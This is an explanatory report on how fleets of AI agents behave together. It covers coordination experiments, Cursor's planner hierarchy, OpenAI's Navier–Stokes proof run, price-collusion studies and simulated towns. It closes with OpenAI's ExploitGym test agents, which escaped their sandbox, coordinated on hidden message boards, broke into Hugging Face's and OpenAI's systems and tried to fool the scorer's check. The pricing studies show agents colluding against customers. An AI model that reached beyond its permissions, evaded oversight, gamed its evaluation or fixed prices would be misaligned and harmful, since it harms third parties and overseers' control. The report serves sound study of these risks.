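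The model affected how the agents worked together more than the prompt did. Agents submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which someone has to merge into the main version. With 80 agents, groups using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. A high merge rate could therefore mislead an operator who looked at nothing else, because the agents in several of these groups mostly avoided one another and produced a poor game.

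### How Cursor arrived at a hierarchy

Roles made a large difference at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Its first agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Each agent read the file, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock prevented two agents from changing the file at once. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Removing the lock helped, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them was responsible for the whole project.

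Cursor then separated planning from doing. Planners studied the code and created tasks, each worker completed one task at a time, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers running at once wrote a web browser of more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

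The design in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* changed several times. In one early version, a planner fixed the whole plan in advance, and agents that had gone in a bad direction could not correct themselves until the next cycle. In the next version, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything, but it paused at random, stopped launching workers and declared the job finished too early.

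The final design has a root planner that is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Workers have no information about the larger project and do not communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the plan, and the planner can revise its plan in response. No person intervened during the week-long run. The staff redirected the agents between runs by rewriting the instructions. An early instruction to implement web standards, for example, had led agents to spend too much effort on obscure, rarely used features.

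Cursor also gave up some control to gain speed. It had required every change to pass through one "integrator" agent, but hundreds of workers soon overwhelmed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also brought work to a halt, because many agents rushed to fix the same typo and got in one another's way. Cursor dropped both requirements and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, which it suggests fixing in a final pass before release. That is reasonable for an experimental browser but would be a poor policy for the support agents, because a final pass cannot take back a refund or an email.

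In July 2026 Cursor tested a newer fleet design against the old one, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Fleets of both designs had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the tests Cursor would use to grade them. After four hours the new fleets passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old fleets passed between 11% and 77%. All the new fleets later reached 100%.

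With the model Grok 4.5, the old fleet saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one. It ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between changes before Cursor paused it, while the new fleet had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old fleet, planners that did not know about one another had built three versions of the same component. The new planners had to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the hierarchy were deciding the same question. They recorded their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settled conflicting changes. That agent resembles the abandoned integrator but handles only conflicts, so it doesn't hold up other work.

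Cursor changed many things at once, so the result does not show which change mattered most. It was also testing its own product. The arrangement may not suit every model. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model showed runaway behaviour that Cursor had not seen with the others, and Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts.

Lin also found that the expensive model was needed mainly for planning. The workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 did everything, but $411 when Opus 4.8 planned for workers using Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5, and the quality was similar. Kim and colleagues found almost the opposite in their web-research tasks, where strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The results may differ because Composer 2.5 is itself a strong model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, it scores about as well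 as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. But a cheap worker that writes good code may still ignore a limit, as some did in Xu and colleagues' office tasks.

Roles helped Cursor much more than they helped Anthropic's game-builders, probably in part because Cursor changed what agents did and whom they could contact, whereas a "CEO" in a prompt is only a title. Cursor's workers had no one to negotiate with, and its planners had no code to write. The tasks were also different. A database either returns the right answer or doesn't, but the game-builders had to judge what a person would enjoy, and Anthropic concluded that its models have poor taste in games.

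### The Navier–Stokes run

In OpenAI's mathematics fleet, agents could exchange messages within their own group, the groups worked separately, and staff redirected them.

The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. The official statement has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. The table is based on OpenAI's account of the run.

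| Stage | What the staff decided | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 1 September 2026 | To try a new internal model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, with different versions going to separate groups. Agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. | Worked on the version they had received and exchanged messages within their group |
| First success | To include some easier questions, such as whether a fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity (the Euler problem) | Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that it can, even with no outside force |
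| New priority | To move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts | Took up the harder problem with that result in hand |
| Exchange of ideas | To encourage varied approaches, and later to have OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gather the most useful insights from each group for new prompts | Supplied the insights. A group of about 10,000 that received such prompts found the proof. |
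| Machine-checked version | To have another model, GPT-6 Astra, put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step | Finished the Lean version and its verification in 17 hours |

The agents proved versions C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started. In the proof, the fluid begins at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, shrinking and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the very large terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth even as the speed becomes infinite.

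The staff gave opposite versions to separate groups, so they did not have to guess the answer. A group pursuing the wrong version would waste computing time but would not mislead the others. The Euler question gave the staff evidence about which of the big problems the agents could solve. If the Euler group started with the first agents, its result arrived with only about 38 of the 88 hours left, so the staff moved most of their resources late and based on one success. An operator with a different kind of job could similarly include a few smaller tasks whose results would show where to send more agents.

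The exchange of ideas also came late. Sharing everything from the start could have drawn all the groups to the same attractive bad idea, but without any sharing, no group could have built on another's progress. Waiting was probably a good compromise. But OpenAI reported no comparison with groups that did not exchange ideas, so it is hard to tell how much the exchange contributed.

Even within the winning group, the agents seem to have worked mostly alone. The 2.7 million messages amount to about 270 per agent, or three an hour if all 10,000 ran throughout. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how so many agents divided the work.

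Such a loose organisation was safe here because Lean would reject a false step even if it had spread from agent to agent. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. Most fleets produce results that have no formal proof, so their operators need other checks.

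Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the run cost several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. More than half of those tokens went on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

### The dispute over credit and data

The fleet built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing a way to construct singularities. Tao (2026), a mathematician, explains that their method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing solution, which amplifies each correction until the correction dominates. Their version for the Euler equations needed an irregular outside force, but the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and a rival team relied heavily on the two men's work.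 Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

The rival team was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. With a lot of help from AI models, including OpenAI's, they had proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force. They announced this about 12 hours before OpenAI published its result. According to Tao, outside events had forced them to release it much earlier than planned.

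Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work, and whether their private material in Codex had played a part. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, he also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations.

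OpenAI agrees that it began its effort because of a rumour, and that the rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It recognises that the two mathematicians were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, says it offered them a joint announcement, and does not intend to claim the prize.

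The rumour clearly affected the outcome, since without it the staff might not have launched the fleet that week. They did not need it to tell them which version of the problem to pursue, because the groups covered all four. OpenAI says the two teams' proofs differ significantly, and their Euler results are certainly different, since only one involves an outside force. These differences make direct copying less likely, but they don't rule out that training on the pair's drafts made the model better at this kind of mathematics. The prompts would be good evidence of where the strategy came from, and OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of them.

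OpenAI's paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, which makes it harder to assign credit. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that this conceals where the strategy came from and what the staff and the agents each contributed. The company's announcement partly answers this objection by describing the staff's main decisions, but it does not show which ideas Codex selected or how the staff worded the follow-up prompts. An operator who expects to share credit, or to defend a claim to it, should save every instruction given during the run along with the results.

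The dispute also matters to anyone who gives unpublished work to a fleet running on another company's models. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs by default, but that people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

A small team went further in the autumn. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof, also checked in Lean, that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster then did the same for Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI's fleet had settled only with a force. They relied heavily on AI and could by then study OpenAI's proof, so their success does not show that the fleet of 10,000 was unnecessary.

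## Predicting what many similar agents will do together

Before launch, an operator needs some idea of what the agents will do together, whichever arrangement it chooses. A trial with one agent predicts this poorly, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### Rare acts in a large fleet

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong during a job, such as signing a contract without permission. If the agents err independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is

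1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the chance for one agent and n is the number of agents. With 1,000 agents this comes to about 9.5%, and with 10,000 agents to about 63%.

When p is this small, the risk of at least one bad act depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p. If an operator switches to a model that errs a tenth as often but launches ten times as many agents, the risk stays about the same.

Error-free tests of one agent are weak evidence that a large fleet will not make errors. After 300 clean runs, an error rate of up to about 1% is still compatible with the results at the 95% confidence level. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 agents would make about ten errors if each ran once. An operator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1 in 10,000 error at least once. It is usually easier to make the error impossible, for example by withholding the signing credentials an agent would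 need to make it.

The risk is different if the agents are copies that all misread the same thing. Suppose the error happens only when a supplier's website contains one unusual phrase, which every copy misreads, and the phrase has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being there on the day. Then either all 1,000 agents sign a bad contract or none do. The average is 0.1 bad contracts per launch, the same as with independent agents. But independent agents produce a single bad contract about once in ten launches, which the company can probably sort out. The copies produce 1,000 at once, possibly after a very long record of clean launches.

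### How many independent agents a fleet is worth

Real fleets fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the company asks 1,000 agents to forecast next winter's electricity price and averages their answers. Averaging helps because some forecasts are too high and others too low, so it helps less if the agents tend to err in the same direction. The effective number of independent agents is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

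Here n is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. n_eff is the number of independent agents whose average would be as accurate as the average of the n correlated agents. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters. For independent agents, that variance is one agent's variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

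With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 9.9, so averaging over the fleet helps about as much as averaging over ten independent agents. Launching 10,000 agents would raise the effective number only to 9.99, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Halving the correlation to 0.05 with 1,000 agents would nearly double it, to 19.6. An operator who wants a better forecast should therefore look for more variety among the agents before paying for more of them.

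The formula assumes that all the agents' errors have the same typical size, that the errors of every pair are equally correlated, and that the operator takes a plain average. It leaves out any mistake that all the agents make every time. If the model always underestimates electricity prices by 5%, averaging more answers will not reveal the error. The formula also doesn't apply to a search in which one success is enough, or to effects that agents have on one another. The 0.1 is only an illustration. An operator can estimate the real figure by giving the agents many questions with known answers and measuring how correlated their errors are.

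On some decisions, copies of the same model can behave almost identically. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran simulated markets in which cheap models from four companies set prices. Each model appeared as a seller 220 times. Every Gemini seller opened at a price of 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, even though the settings allowed random variation. The GPT and DeepSeek sellers opened at widely varying prices, so you can't infer one model's uniformity from another's.

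Agents built on the same model will probably differ less from one another than people would. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 100 such agents choose where to look for food, with bigger rewards in places where a predator was more likely to strike. The spread in the agents' appetite for risk was roughly half the spread among 764 people who had done the same task. Giving the agents different written attitudes to risk made them vary much more. The study used only one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, but it suggests that an operator can make agents' choices less correlated by varying their instructions, as well as by using several models.

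### Conformity, crowding and lost facts

When Anthropic started 30 identical agents together, 18 of them named their line of work "mvp-game-loop". Agents also made matching choices in other cases. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents built either ray tracers (programs that draw realistic light) or compilers that could compile themselves. These agents could contact one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

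Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in the experiment, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its models. That seems right for agents from different companies. A single operator's fleet may well be closer to the experiment, since the quickest way to start 1,000 agents is to give them all the same model and instruction.

Conformity does the most damage when agents share something scarce. The job queue that accepted 117 requests received 2.4 million, which 22 agents could send in about an hour if each asked 30 times a second. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing, though its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. The queue's owner can also cap the requests it accepts from each agent, which works even if the agents never agree on rules.

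A group can also make a worse decision than one of its members would have made with all the information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but additional facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

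In groups using Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups using the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would have done so 31% of the time, so discussion helped most models little or not at all. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If the facts fit in one agent's context window, it is therefore better to collect them and let that agent decide than to have a group discuss them. If they do not fit, each agent could first list what it knows that the others may not.

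Agents can also trust one another too readily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough for it to identify the liar eventually. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed right about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

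These two failures make it hard to write a good instruction about trust. "Be sceptical of other agents" would help against the lying scout but would make it even harder for the one agent with the decisive fact to persuade the other three. An operator can ask agents for evidence instead. For example, an agent that reports an exit fee should attach the clause, so the others can check the fee whether or not they trust the agent.

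### Prices that no instruction asked for

Flooded queues and bad votes hurt the operator, so it has a reason to notice them. But price collusion may raise the operator's profits while its customers pay more. Such collusion can arise even if every agent follows its instructions and nobody has asked for high prices.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, where all paid the same wholesale price and each was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Identical prices alone would not prove collusion, since competing sellers with the same costs may also charge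 the same price. Anthropic calls the result collusion but gives no figure for how far prices rose above the competitive level.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price alone, was 1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents could see past prices and their own sales and profits, but they could not communicate and did not know how demand worked.

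Both versions of the instruction told the agents to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. One added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and it led to an average price of about 1.69, well above the competitive level. The other added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and it led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to what a single owner could have made. Neither version mentions cooperation, and few merchants would expect the choice between them to affect their customers.

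When the researchers asked agents with the first wording whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the second wording did not work by teaching them something new. Fear of price wars seems to contribute to the high prices. Fish and colleagues reran rounds of their simulations after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the average price rose by 0.039. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes were small, and the researchers had also erased the agent's other notes, so this fear probably explains only part of the high prices.

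Fish and colleagues tried to reduce collusion by telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often. Economists would expect the instruction to work, because the threat of a later price war matters less to sellers who care less about the future.

A merchant who asks the model whether it would lead a seller into collusion will be falsely reassured. GPT-4 answered no when researchers asked it this question.

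Later models show the effect too, though it varies a good deal. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first wording, and the average price was 1.79. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the first wording. But only 5% of those runs exceeded the single owner's price, and with the second wording the average price was below the competitive level. The finding that wording matters therefore held up better than the original finding that both wordings lead to high prices.

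The main challenge comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that collusion weakens when sellers differ, as they usually do outside the laboratory. Most of the paper's sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" sellers were told to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
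| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| Two sellers, one with less market data | 7% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Lee's results suggest that it may be unsafe to rely on five sellers, or a mixture of models, to keep prices down. In markets of four sellers, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, Gemini agents 72%, and DeepSeek agents only 24%. The fragility of collusion that Keppo and colleagues found may therefore partly be a property of DeepSeek's models, although they confirmed their main findings with GPT-5-mini.

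Mixing models did not reliably help either. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the extra profit, more than markets with either model alone. A market with one seller of each kind captured almost none, but that improvement was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

High prices do not always benefit the sellers. In 4 of 20 markets, the Gemini agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the most profitable price of 2.05, and each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative arrangement. The GPT agents drifted above the most profitable price in 14 of 20 markets without settling. An operator who looked only at profits could mistake such a market for a competitive one, even though its customers were paying more than a cartel would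 have charged.

Warnings in the prompt are a weak remedy. Garra found that a warning lowered prices without eliminating the problem. Reducing the agents' profits by the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller worked best. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, so a warning is still worth including. An operator whose agents set prices should also estimate the competitive price and compare the agents' prices with it, because the problem won't show up in the agents' instructions or assurances.

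### Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back. The other ten carry on, return with a full catch and go unpunished, so fewer captains may turn back next time.

Bariach and Law argue that agents with good values may not have good effects as a group, and that they will also meet agents with different values or none. Agents mostly lack the norms, reputations and laws that encourage restraint in people. Bariach and Law still consider it essential to train each model well, but they want equally serious work on the conditions and incentives that agents share.

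The boat example supports only part of this. The ninety well-behaved captains did no harm as a group, and the other ten caused the trouble. An operator that chooses every agent in its fleet can leave out agents like those ten. The example also depends on captains learning that restraint puts them at a disadvantage. An agent does not necessarily change its values because a rival did better, though its operator may replace it with one that catches more fish.

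The queue and the pricing games are better evidence that agents that behave well individually can produce bad outcomes as a group. Arguably, a well-behaved agent would have considered what happens if every agent asks 30 times a second, or would have cared about the customers. In that case the individual agents are at fault, and better training might fix the problem. The distinction hardly matters to an operator trying to predict a fleet. A lone agent has nobody to collude with and no crowd to join, so testing one agent would not have revealed the problem either way.

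There is good evidence that training helps. Mythos 5 did far better than older models at using facts that only one member of a group held. Newer models were also better at spotting the lying scout, reached truces more often when they had incompatible orders, and merged more of their work when building a game. If this continues, operators may need fewer rules about sharing information and files.

But Anthropic, which ran these tests, concluded that neither greater intelligence nor good values in each agent naturally produces coordination. People outside the group also don't always want it to coordinate better. Agents that are good at pooling facts and keeping agreements would do better on a hiring panel, but they would also be better at fixing prices as a cartel unless something restrained them. Better models are therefore a weaker answer to Bariach and Law when the group's interests conflict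 with those of its customers or neighbours.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues come close to the opposite view in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They argue that many limited agents can be safer than one very capable system, because each has a narrow job and people can inspect what passes between them. For example, they say no single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication at once. They warn that an orchestrator with unlimited access would undo the benefit, and they accept that markets and votes among agents bring risks such as collusion. They rely largely on comparisons with firms, markets and living organisms, and they do not claim that such groups are always preferable.

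The two positions can be combined. Hyland and colleagues attribute the group's greater safety to permissions, records and rules of exchange, which are much of what Bariach and Law want people to design. A thousand identical agents with broad permissions and an open forum would satisfy neither position.

An operator's influence over the environment depends on who else has agents in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations have agreed on rules, and open settings with no central authority. The company can limit how often its own shop agents contact a supplier, but it cannot limit other chains' agents that are looking for cheaper electricity the same week. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between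 platforms.

### Trial runs in stages

An operator can find many group effects before launch by running more and more agents together in a copy of the real setting. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how the company with 300 shops might do this.

| Agents | What to run | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, repeated 100 times | Ordinary shops, with two or three wordings of the instruction and each model under consideration | How often separate runs make the same choice and the same mistake |
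| 10 together | The same work, with two agents given conflicting orders and one given a fact the others lack | Whether the agents stop and ask, and whether the fact reaches the final recommendation |
| 50 together | A simulated supplier that can answer only five enquiries at a time | Requests per agent, waiting times and attempts to get round the queue |
| 150, then 300 | The whole job at its full length, with no power to commit the company | All of the above, and how many shops end up with the same supplier |

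The company should decide beforehand what result would stop it from adding more agents. Per-agent figures are especially useful. If each agent sends about ten enquiries in a group of ten but forty in a group of fifty, the agents are reacting to one another or to the shortage, and the total number of enquiries will grow much faster than the fleet.

Operators should be wary of assuming that results from the smaller trials will scale in proportion to the full fleet. Suppose the supplier can answer 1,000 enquiries an hour and each agent sends nine an hour. A hundred agents stay within that limit. With 120 agents, 80 enquiries an hour go unanswered, the agents that sent them try again, and the repeated enquiries add to the backlog. If a full-size rehearsal is too expensive, the company can start the real job with the largest number of agents it has tested and add more gradually while watching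 the same figures.

Tests should use the exact mixture of models that will run. In Lee's markets, two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling in most runs, while mixtures of the other three models usually settled. A mixture can thus be as unstable as its least stable model, and testing the other models separately would not reveal this. Tests should also vary the contexts, for instance by giving agents different starting points, information and attitudes to risk. If the results change a lot between two harmless-looking wordings, as they did for Fish and colleagues, the company should expect a third wording to produce unexpected results too.

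Each trial has to last long enough to catch late changes. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within 30 rounds, but others were still drifting after 200. Lee decided against stopping runs early because a pilot had shown that this would miss late changes.

The number of trials matters too, and a run with 300 agents counts as only one. Lee found correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 between different stretches of the same run. By the formula for effective numbers, four stretches with a correlation of 0.75 count as only 1.2 independent ones. So a log of a million actions may contain very little evidence about what would happen in the next run. Even after 20 separate rehearsals without a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

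The company should look at every run as well as the average. Lee's Gemini markets averaged 72% of the extra profit from collusion, but 16 of the 20 runs were close to the maximum and the other four were stuck at the ruinous price of 3.00.

### What a simulated town can and cannot establish

Some of the longest trials so far took place in Emergence World, a simulated town where agents live together, use more than 120 tools and remember past events. *Emergence World* (2026) describes an experiment that ran for 15 days of real time. To study how an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours, researchers used one model for all the agents in some versions of the town and mixed models from different companies in others. The agents could vote to create or delete other agents and to redistribute money, and some of these decisions were irreversible.

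*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports very different results across the towns. The town run on Grok lost all 10 of its agents within four days. The Gemini town kept all 10, but there was conflict and destruction of property towards the end. The GPT-5-mini town lost all 10 with little violence. The mixed town kept three.

Such a trial can show that an outcome is possible. Questioning a single agent could not have shown that a town of them might die out in less than a week. The late trouble in the Gemini town is also a good reason to run long trials, because an observer who left after a few days might have reported a success.

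It is much harder to say that one model is safer than another. The ten agents in a town affect one another constantly, so each town provides only one observation of how such a group turns out. If all four towns had the same 50% chance of losing everybody, whatever model they used, two losses out of four would be the most likely result. The towns failed in different ways, which suggests that the model mattered, but repeating each town many times would be a far better test.

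An operator can also infer less from the simulation because nobody enforced the town's rules. The town had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but reports had no effect and no crime was punished. A company that blocks forbidden actions may therefore see quite different behaviour. It could run its own simulation in a sealed-off copy of its system, with and without the barriers, to find out how much of the agents' good behaviour depends on them.

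A rehearsal is least informative about other organisations' agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that in a simulated town one party runs every agent and the software that applies the rules, while a buyer's agent and a seller's agent usually work for different organisations. The company can build a simulated supplier for its 300 shop agents to deal with, but it has to guess which model the real supplier uses and what instructions the supplier's agents have.

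## How OpenAI's test agents came to attack Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face also began with a test. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack, which no person had ordered.

The best evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

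### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR, under the instructions an agent could use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used any other route. These agents had a clear written limit, unlike the agents in AuthorizationBench, which had to infer theirs.

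OpenAI gave the agents no direct access to the internet, but it left out several safeguards that it applies to its public products, because it wanted to find out the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

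### From a missing file to an attack

The trouble started two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared internal service that supplied agents with software. On 12 May another agent, which needed a different missing file, left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. The table, which draws on both accounts, shows what followed.

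| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | At about this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some agents on the internet |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the agents and let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt the service (which erased the messages) and restarted the tests |
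| 8–9 July | Got back onto the internet, set up new message boards and took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running | OpenAI did not notice |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials that were exposed online | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11 July | Extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then ran their own commands on them | OpenAI did not notice |
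| 12–13 July | Spread through Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | Kept working their way into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
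| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

By the end, the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data, but the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from its internal systems.

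### How the agents organised themselves

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same place. "We've found other agents!" one of them reasoned. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents found ways to communicate more than once. Different agents had set up a smaller message board five hours before the 8 July request, and others had done much the same in May.

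About ten hours after the first request, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave its notes to this agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] and which became the main coordinator. PHASEONE[big] sent out hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments on the board fell from about a fifth on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents also passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. OpenAI had not intended the agents to have a shared board or to form something like a hierarchy on it.

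Some agents looked for credentials, some developed ways into other systems, and others mainly coordinated. They adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid undoing one another's work, with mixed success. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another complained that its requests to pause were having no effect. METR found it hard to tell how much this coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

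The board let agents run some experiments that none could have run alone. Agents risked failing their own tasks, or ending their own runs, so that the others could learn from the result. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent authorised an experiment but told the volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer tried something that appears to have ended its run for good, and the other agents warned each other not to repeat it.

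Some agents described their choice to volunteer as altruistic, but many volunteers had little to lose because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that had proposed one line of experiments cancelled its attempt minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

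### An attack that could not improve the score

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they spent the next few days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. As METR understands it, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night, and OpenAI confirms that the extra work did not raise their score.

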